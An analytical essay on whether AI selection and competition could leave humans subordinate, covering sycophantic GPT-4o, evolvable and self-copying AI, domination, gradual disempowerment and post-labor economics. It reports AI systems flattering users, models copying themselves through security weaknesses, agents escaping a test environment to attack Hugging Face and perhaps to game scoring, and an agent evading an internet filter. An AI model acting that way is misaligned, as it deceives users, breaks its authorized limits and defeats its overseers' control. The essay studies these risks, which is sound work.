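In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Selecting for approval had produced the appearance of usefulness, one of the traits Hendrycks predicted.

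User demand also kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for several more months. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers after many users protested, some because they were attached to its manner. OpenAI still withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the developer made the final decision, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding would suggest.

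In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that such behaviour is not really deception. He writes that a moth whose wings fool birds leaves more descendants, while a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. The GPT-4o episode suggests otherwise. If users approve of answers that mislead them, and a developer trains the next version on that approval, then misleading people affects which traits the next version has, even if the model doesn't want anything.

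But developers can also correct a trait while they make a successor. The Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, separates selection from correction:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly a model shows the trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which is positive when models with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the average change in the trait between a model and its successors, weighted by the number of successors.

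Suppose half of all models conceal their mistakes (z = 1) and leave 1.1 successors each, while the other half do not (z = 0) and leave 1.0. Selection raises the average z from 0.50 to 0.524. If developers also remove 5% of the trait from every successor by retraining, the average falls to just under 0.498. Small corrections can cancel a fairly large copying advantage, but only if developers notice the trait and keep correcting it.

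Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on tests of alignment (whether a system does what people intend) and that competition has given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools. This is some evidence against the view that competition simply makes models more selfish. But a model that had learned to recognise the tests would also score well, so the scores are better evidence about visible faults than hidden ones.

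### Breeding for intelligence

Breeding may also be a poor comparison because of what people select AI for. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. They think a breeder scenario may turn into an ecosystem one.

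People select AI systems for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving them and escaping their control. By comparison, breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, claims that animal breeding made species easier to control, but that breeding AI for intelligence will make it harder to control.

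Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. This shows that skill alone does not produce a wish to escape. But it is weak evidence about systems that write software and operate servers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Boudry and Müller's team also disagree about whether it matters that people cannot see inside the systems. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry answers that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but ignorance matters more when a single failure can do more harm, and a dog that turned vicious might bite only a few people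 before its owner dealt with it.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI has more than one breeder. A developer may select for docility, but websites then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that their variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. He is right that this is not blind selection, but it can still produce harmful systems. If one buyer in a thousand wants an aggressive system and can copy it cheaply, such systems will exist, whatever the other 999 prefer.

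### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich grant that machines would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. They think truly blind selection over many generations could produce systems that compete for resources and resist being switched off.

Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, shows on a small scale how blind selection can act on programs that are not intelligent. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how short programs in Tierra copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Faster-copying programs appeared first. Parasites that nobody had designed then appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites. Cooperation also evolved.

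Unlike the main evolutionary argument, the case for evolvable AI does not require machines that are smarter than humans. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without thinking, and warns that any efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need. Szathmáry fears that such a system could replace humans or at least dominate them.

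He and his co-authors compare this possibility to earlier "major transitions" in evolution, when things that had reproduced separately became parts of a new kind of individual. Single cells formed bodies, for example, and ancient microbes merged to form complex cells. The comparison is speculative, because no AI system has yet gone through anything similar. It also does not clearly imply extinction, since the microbes that became parts of cells are extremely numerous today, although they can no longer live by themselves.

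Nobody has yet shown blind selection among modern AI systems in the wild. Müller and colleagues discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry observes that people chose the tests, so the process is still selective breeding by humans.

The evidence that AI systems can copy themselves is stronger. *Reply to Boudry* cites a 2025 study in which systems replicated without explicit instructions, and a 2026 study in which models exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorized copies of themselves. *Reply to Boudry* acknowledges that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to act on the copies, they would also have to keep finding computing power, avoid removal, and pass on differences that affected their success.

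In July 2026, agents based on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* argues that the line between domesticated and feral AI collapsed at that point. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of systems it has bred, but no line of descendants is known to have evolved from these agents. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. If so, the pressure came from the developers' scoring and not from a struggle to survive in the wild.

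If self-copying systems did escape, efforts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that any imperfect control will select for ways to evade it, and the summary from Szathmáry's institute calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

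This is too pessimistic about imperfect control. Suppose that each escaped copy makes b new copies and defenders remove a fraction c of them in time. Each copy then leaves on average

R = b × (1 − c)

survivors. If b is 5 and defenders remove 90%, R is 0.5 and the line dies out. It contains only 1 / (1 − R) = 2 copies on average, including the first, so it has few chances to produce a version that evades removal. If defenders remove only 80.2%, R is 0.99 and the average line contains 100 copies. And if one new version evades them well enough to cut removal to 70%, its R is 1.5 and it can spread. Defenders do not need perfection, but they need a large margin and an early start. Humans eradicated smallpox with imperfect measures, although Boudry notes that it is the only human disease they have eradicated.

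Boudry expects a long contest instead of a catastrophe. Hackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while the AI systems depend on people. A parasite with several hosts can exterminate one and live on the others, as a skin fungus has done to some frog species. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI, so his dispute with Müller's team is mostly about how near the danger is.

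In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators cannot enforce the line between breeding and ecosystem without a way to measure it. The average number of surviving copies a system makes without human approval would be one possible measure.

### Competition between machines that plan

Boudry and Friederich think that blind selection may matter less as intelligence grows. They argue that a superintelligent system would plan its own improvements and would have no reason to rely on trial and error. But companies that plan carefully can still go bankrupt, and competition among several planning machines could likewise select against any that spent resources on anything but growth.

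*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes where such competition could lead. Its scenarios begin with uploads, human minds copied into computers. An upload that buys arithmetic or language from a specialized program works more efficiently than one that does everything itself. Competitive uploads hand over more and more functions, eventually including decisions about their own lives, while those that prefer to do things themselves lose ground. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious.

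In Bostrom's other scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, friendship and jokes because these inclinations helped, or at least did not much hurt, our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants. Nothing guarantees that this will remain true. Animals and people also prove their quality through displays that take a lot of energy or resources, such as a peacock's tail, so play and art might survive as displays of this kind. Bostrom considers this possible but is sceptical.

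He thinks people can afford such pleasures today partly because they have far fewer children than they could support. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Children take years to grow up, but an upload could copy itself almost at once. If the number of copies doubled every week, one upload would become more than 8.5 billion after 33 weeks, and no economy could keep pace. Income per mind would fall until most could barely afford to run.

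Bostrom is challenging the belief that evolution's good results so far show that it will keep producing them, not predicting any of this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to consider evolution's record would live on one of the others and see a long history of success.

His scenarios depend on free copying and on competition fierce enough to make small inefficiencies a disadvantage. Monopolies, inherited wealth and laws all weaken such competition. But a society would need to keep these protections for as long as anyone could copy minds cheaply, and a rival society that dropped them might outgrow it.

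Bostrom therefore argues that, if evolution tends in this direction, the only lasting remedy is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It would change what succeeds in competition, for instance by limiting how often anyone may copy themselves. A singleton could preserve what people value, but everyone else's future would then depend on its decisions, which is a form of subordination whether other people or machines are in charge.

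## Could humans be subordinate to machines that mean no harm?

Bostrom's singleton might treat everyone well and still decide everyone's future. Step 4 of the evolutionary argument allows for this with the phrase "whatever it intends", which has two readings. On the first, subordination is a status people have whenever another party could overrule them at will, even if it never does. On the second, subordination is the result of a process in which people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back, even though no machine ever tried to gain power. The first reading depends on what freedom is, and the second on how firms and governments would behave once they no longer needed people.

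### The kindly master

The status reading comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom by contrast with slavery. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, uses the example of a slave whose kindly master never gives him orders and lets him live as he pleases. Pettit thinks this slave is not free at all, because everything he does depends on his master's permission. Under the more familiar idea of negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want, so the slave is free until his master interferes.

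Pettit calls the master's power "domination". In his definition, quoted in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. A party that has this capacity dominates even if it never uses it. Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can choose it without having to consider the affected people's interests as those people see them.

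Without the word "arbitrary", the definition would apply to every government. A tax office interferes with nearly everyone, but in a working democracy people can challenge a tax bill in court, argue against the tax in public and vote out the government that imposed it. For Pettit, power is compatible with freedom when the people subject to it can effectively contest how it is used.

Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" makes domination a matter of degree, and the degree depends on what would stop the stronger party if it tried. Any five of your neighbours could overpower you, so on a strict reading they already dominate you, which may make the definition seem too broad. But the degree is small, because they would first have to agree and would afterwards have to deal with the police.

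### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this account to machines. He begins with a remark from 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Most researchers who worry about such machines try to work out how to make them friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
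2. A superintelligent machine would have the power to interfere in human choices.
3. It could outwit any human attempt to limit that power.
4. Friendliness would change what the machine wanted to do, but not what it could do.
5. Humans would therefore be unfree, however well the machine treated them.

Sparrow concludes that humans would be the machine's slaves. He uses the word as republican political philosophers do, for anyone who lives at a master's mercy, so even a well-treated pet is enslaved. This sense is broader than the one in step 5, because it does not require forced labour.

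Sparrow argues that a friendly machine's power over us would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for our benefit, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He holds that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must listen to people and that people must be able to stop them if their reasons fail to convince. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. A machine that asked humanity what it wanted, and then carefully did it, would meet the first requirement but not the second.

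Sparrow also considers a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but maintains that the machine would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to. Only a machine that could not act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and adds that permanently fixed motives would be dangerous if the designers had misunderstood what people need.

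Sparrow's answer relies heavily on the word "could". A surgeon could kill an unconscious patient, but few people would call her patients slaves, partly because a court would punish her. Nobody could punish a superintelligence, so people's only protection would be its design. Sparrow would be right to say that they lived at the machine's mercy if they had to take the designers' word that it was safe. But if they had verified that it could never come to want to harm them, it is hard to see what freedom they would still lack.

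Pettit's "eyeball test" is a practical way to detect domination. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether domination by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. His comparison with God is strong, because an all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life at will, and many believers do not feel wronged by this. But they also believe that God is perfectly good, and nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a machine. Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets. If so, the loss of freedom is a serious harm to weigh against others,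 such as dying of a disease that the machine could have cured.

Sparrow accepts his third premise for the sake of argument, calling it "an article of faith" in the writing about superintelligence. If the premise is true, subordination does not depend on the machine's intentions. Otherwise, people have some way to check the machine, and their freedom depends on how good that check is.

### Laws, rivals and off switches

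A law can restrain a machine only if someone can enforce it. Today courts enforce laws on machines through their owners, by fining a company or ordering it to shut a system down. As long as this works, the machine does not dominate anyone, although the company that owns it might.

A rival machine could also act as a check. But if people can command neither machine, they are subordinate to both, and the conflict between the machines protects them only by accident. They are better off only if they can move their support from one machine to the other, as a town might once have done with a king and a baron.

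An off switch is a useful check on a machine only if people can afford to use it. Suppose a town lets a machine run its water supply, and returning to human operators would cost an amount C. The residents will put up with any decision that harms them by less than C. In the first year, when the old staff still know the pumps, C might be $1 million. Ten years later, when the staff have retired and the manuals are out of date, C might be $20 million. The machine can then do twenty times as much harm before anyone stops it, even though the switch still works and the machine is no more intelligent than before.

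Humans could be subordinate to machines even if they consented to it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who are tired of making decisions and let a machine choose their dinner, their partners and their vote. It calls them "happy slaves", a phrase from the political theorist Don Herzog. They chose this life, but someone who sells himself into slavery is still a slave. An employee who takes orders all day but can resign with a month's notice is much freer. People's freedom depends on whether they can leave an arrangement, not on whether they entered it willingly.

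*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test for humanity as a whole. Survivors would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and had no realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions doesn't meet this test by itself, because people often delegate while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. But a right to switch off the water supply is not a realistic option if using it would leave the town without water.

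### Disempowerment without a master

Domination in Pettit's sense requires somebody who dominates. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose control of their future even if nobody dominated them. *Position* presents the argument for a machine-learning conference. The central claim is that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed people to take part.

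Firms pay wages because they need workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. Songs, customs and ideas spread only if people pass them on, which limits how much a culture can harm the people who carry it. If machines become better and cheaper in all these roles, firms, states and cultures can neglect people with less harm to themselves.

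Humans could become subordinate to machines even if no machine seeks power. A manager might replace a department with software to cut costs, and an official might automate a benefits office to shorten queues. These changes also reinforce one another. Automated firms can use their profits to lobby for favourable laws, and machine-made entertainment and news can make people more willing to accept the result.

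A strike shows how people would lose leverage. If taxes on wages and on what workers buy supply 60% of a state's revenue, a general strike threatens 60% of its income, and the government has to negotiate. If machines produce nearly everything and workers account for only 5%, the government can wait for the strikers to give up. The workers have the same legal right to strike in both cases. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

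States that live on oil are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. The Persian Gulf monarchies give citizens little say in government, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet they still do well in many democracies, where they vote in large numbers. Norway and the pensioners suggest that people can keep their influence after they stop being economically useful, provided they already have strong institutions. But Norway's judges, soldiers and civil servants are still Norwegians, and citizens of a state run by machines would not have that protection either.

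In an interview with Alexander Kruel about AI risk, Peter Gacs told a parable about the same process. He had invented it almost forty years earlier, when he assumed that the Soviet Union and the United States would both last into the age of very smart machines. War breaks out between them, and each government asks its computer what to do. The Soviet computer advises dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American computer advises dropping it on the Pentagon. The advice is right for both sides. The Americans have enough common sense left to ignore it, but the more disciplined Soviets obey and win the war, and machines rule from then on.

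Gacs used the sudden ending to illustrate a process that he thought was very gradual. People give up decisions to machines every day, sometimes because it helps them compete. The parable also shows a limit to LeCun's reassurance that clever people often work for less clever bosses, because a boss who cannot judge the advice he gets, and who loses whenever he ignores it, is in charge only in name.

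The parable makes the process look more inevitable than it is, because in it the advice is correct and one bad decision is fatal. In peacetime, a country that ignores good advice usually just grows a little more slowly, and it may accept that to keep control. The pressure to follow the advice is strongest in wars and in markets where losing firms go out of business.

### Ownership, votes and advocates

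Critics of gradual disempowerment point out that people have sources of influence besides their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that humans may stop earning wages but finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because some people will still own capital. That capital will bring in a large income, and its owners can have AI systems invest it.

This is a good reply for people who own something. By the essay's own account, these owners would be a small fraction of humanity, and everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on the state. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares the owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others.

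Owners could grow richer and still lose influence. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and its human owners spend half of that. Their wealth then grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years. If other firms reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, the human owners' wealth relative to those firms roughly halves over the same period. This matters only if no human owns the other firms. If people own all the firms and can dismiss whoever runs them, the reinvested profits belong to people too. The ownership reply therefore works as long as the law requires every machine to have a human owner and the owners stay attentive.

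*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal entity for AI agents called an A-corp, considers the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. It answers that governments can tax them and give the money to people who lose their jobs. An income tax makes people work less partly because they value leisure. AI systems may not value it, so a state might be able to tax them heavily without reducing output much. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper answers that humans will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

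If most voters in a democracy saw that they were losing control, they could probably pass laws to stop it. Defenders of the gradual argument reply that governments have done too little about climate change, even though scientists have warned of serious harm for decades. But governments have acted on climate change, slowly and at some cost. A slow response may also be enough for disempowerment if that happens slowly, unless people become much harder to organize, or much easier for the government to ignore, before the majority is convinced.

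People might also use machines to defend themselves against machines. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose "agent advocates", AI agents that users control and that protect users' choices. They expect "platform agents", controlled by the companies that already dominate search, communication and shopping, to deepen surveillance and make it harder for customers to leave. Agent advocates would require public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards for safety and for connecting different systems, and market regulation.

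In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes that advanced AI will help people coordinate without central control. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle conflicts over nuisances such as noise and smoke by bargaining, if bargaining takes little time or money. A resident has no time to negotiate with an airport and ten thousand neighbours about night flights, but an AI agent might be able to do it for her.

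Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that AI representatives for individuals would help but are not "The Solution". It would be worse if only companies and states had good representation, and *Gradual Disempowerment* itself recommends developing such delegates. But companies and states can use AI too, and they may gain more from it. A large company now relies on the thinking of thousands of people, who lose information and disagree, and AI could remove much of that handicap. So an individual might have a far better negotiator than today but face an opponent that had improved even more.

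*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares people with AI advocates to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Humans in the city make all the important decisions, and some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. This usefully extends Russell's gorilla problem, because gorillas also have human advocates. Some gorillas survive in protected parks because of those advocates, but they still have no control over what happens to the forest. People would have more control than gorillas do if they could instruct and replace their AI advocates, which no gorilla can do with its human ones.

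An advocate also pursues only what its client wants. The essay on representatives points out that economic remedies ignore where human preferences come from. If people had already learned from machine-made culture to want less control, faithful advocates would help them give up control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the whole form of the argument because he thinks gradual scenarios rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. Jedlička thinks real people would notice, form movements and fight back. They might even do so before the machines arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.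 He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

He is right that people rarely accept large losses quietly, and that scenarios without opposition are too simple. But opposition can fail, and a conflict over AI could push governments to automate their police and armies. Protest movements also lose leverage when the economy no longer needs their members. Duvenaud does not think the outcome is inevitable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists his recommendations: tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organize, and learning how to steer civilization. At least the first three are forms of the negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing.

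### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Duvenaud also co-wrote, looks for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It measures what it calls situational disempowerment, which is narrower than humanity's loss of control. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

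A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Transcripts seldom reveal what a user values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied fabricated information. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

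| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had actually acted against his or her values | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | none detected |

The rates are low, but 0.076% of a hundred million conversations a day would be 76,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so. The ratings are also rough, because although more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels.

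About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the personal conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent Claude's words unchanged. A few users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Even this is not domination in Pettit's sense, since Claude had only the power these users gave it, and they could end the conversation.

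In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those that put users at moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave fewer positive ratings, presumably because they knew by then that something had gone wrong.

This supports part of the gradual argument, because people may not resist a loss of control that they enjoy or do not notice. It is also relevant to whether buyers would select against harmful traits. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, which developers use to reward good answers in training, would favour disempowering ones. They used 360 prompts designed to invite such answers. Picking the answers that the model scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.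 Training of this kind might therefore do little to correct the problem, but the test gives no sign that it would make it much worse.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes for people to complain about, leaving other problems as a larger share of the sample.

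The study is much weaker evidence about the economy. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, one of the areas where people are handing over the most paid work. By the study's definition, a programmer who lets Claude write all her code loses nothing as long as her beliefs and values stay intact. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry about her, because her employer may stop needing her.

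### The pauses of 2026

The best recent evidence that people can still take decisions back comes from OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal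 tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

These systems had exceeded their authority, and people stopped them. The company was willing to delay a valuable product despite having strong competitors. This counts against the idea that competition always forces developers to continue, and it shows that Sparrow's third premise is not yet true of the most capable systems. The premise could still become true, because these systems fall well short of the machines that step 3 predicts.

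The check was also slow. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People cannot use an off switch on a system if they do not know what it is doing, and a week would be a long time if the system were copying itself.

OpenAI's managers paused the training, but neither the public nor the company whose systems the agents had attacked could have done so. The episode therefore shows that some people have power over the machines, though most people may still have very little.

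Finally, these pauses caused relatively little disruption outside the company, because nobody had yet built a business or a public service around a model that OpenAI had not released. Many users had protested when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, even though it was only a chatbot they liked. Hospitals, banks and ministries that had reorganized their work around a model and dismissed the staff who used to do it would have a strong reason to oppose a pause, even if they agreed that the model was exceeding its authority.

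## Would subordinate humans be killed, exploited or kept?

People who could no longer overrule machines would have lost control of their future, but that alone would not determine whether they lived comfortably, were forced to work or died. Humans have long had such power over other animals and have used it in very different ways.

### What became of animals under human power

| Fate | Example | What led to it |
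|---|---|---|
| Deliberate extermination | The thylacine, a wolf-like marsupial | Tasmanian farmers blamed it for killing sheep, and the government paid for dead ones |
| Extermination through use | Steller's sea cow | Hunters ate the last of them within thirty years of its discovery |
| Loss of habitat | Orangutans | People want the land for timber and palm oil |
| Farming | Chickens | People want meat and eggs |
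| Companionship | Dogs | People like them, and once needed them for hunting and guarding |
| Life alongside people, mostly unnoticed | House mice | Buildings and food scraps suit them |

An animal's fate depended mostly on whether people had a use for it and whether it stood in the way of something else they wanted. Its intelligence mattered little. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet little more than a hundred thousand are left, while more than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time.

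Chickens, like sheep, have enormous selective value and no control over their lives. Farmers kill most of those bred for meat within about two months, although a chicken can live for years. Humans could likewise have high selective value in a future where twenty billion of them live in misery.

These fates can also change quickly. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. The number of horses has since recovered to more than 6 million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. The decline shows that being useful gives an animal little protection once something cheaper can do its work, which weakens Butler's expectation that machines would look after people as owners look after a useful horse.

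### When would enslavement pay?

A master profits from forced labour only if the work is worth more than the worker's food, shelter and guards. If machines can do the same work, they set a limit on what it is worth. Suppose a machine-hour costs c and yields m units of some product, and a person makes h units an hour. Nobody will pay more for the person's units than a machine would charge, so an hour of the person's work is worth at most

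v = c × h / m

If a machine-hour costs $1 and yields 10 units, a person who makes 1 unit an hour can earn at most $0.10 an hour, or $1 in a ten-hour day. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day. If staying alive costs that much, a free worker could not live on the wage, and a slave owner would lose $2 a day before paying for guards. A machine that cared only about output would not enslave anyone under these conditions.

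The same formula shows when enslavement would be profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that robots are still clumsy at some task, so a machine-hour costs $20 and produces half as much as an hour of human work. An hour of a person's work is then worth $40, and ten hours of forced labour bring in $400 for a few dollars of food. Similarly, slave owners in the Americas bought people because land was plentiful and willing workers were scarce.

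Enslavement is therefore most likely if machines take control while they still need human manual labor. This could happen, since robotics lags behind software. But the machines could also hire people, who would need no guards and be less likely to sabotage the work. They would have a reason to use force only if it was cheaper than paying wages, and only until robots could do the work.

The value of human mental work could fall very fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the price of the machine-hour in the first example fell 13-fold, an hour of the person's work would be worth less than a cent.

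The person would still earn the price of one unit an hour, however cheap units became. So falling prices would not make her poorer if she could live on what machines produce cheaply. But she would struggle to get by if she also needed land and energy, which machines need too and cannot increase the supply of as easily.

### Gains from trade without a living wage

Some economists answer that people will always have something to sell. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI system for two hamburgers, she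 gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI system gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

The gain is real but limited. The AI system will never give more than four hamburgers for a video, because it could make the video itself with the energy of four hamburgers. If the person has to eat five hamburgers for every video she makes, she will starve even on the best terms available.

Her energy is also worth far more to the AI system than her work. The system could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she used to make one, so it would gain more by taking her energy than by trading with her. *Comparative advantage and AI* explains that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, and does not rule out that one party could gain even more by killing the other and taking its property. The essay also rejects the idea that European colonists hardly traded with Native Americans.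 The fur trade lasted more than two centuries, and the colonists still took most of the land.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the horse to make this point. He accepts Ricardo's mathematics but notes that it assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

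Even machines that respected property might outbid people for what people need. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that computing power will stay limited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks and leave people well-paid work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that, as Smith acknowledges, people and AI systems may compete for other scarce things, such as energy. It adds that the remaining jobs may change too fast for people to learn them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* states that "no iron law of economics" guarantees enough jobs, or pay above any threshold.

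Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. His *What About The Horses?* (2025) answers the comparison with horses, which many readers had raised against his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The earlier essay argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialize, and that humans own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other humans make. Horses, by contrast, did not own the tractors that replaced them. This difference is a good reason to expect decent wages while people remain in charge, but subordinate humans might own nothing, or keep their property only as long as the machines allowed.

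The same condition applies to a more radical forecast. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett warns that wages could fall too low to live on. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil still expect most people to become much richer, because they will also have income from investments and other sources. Their company has a commercial interest in automation.

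Near-term forecasts are much milder. In the most extreme 2030 scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs grow faster than they otherwise would.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks ants could do work worth paying for. She is answering a common objection to the hope that powerful machines would trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Going by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the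 insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, which is much harder for people.

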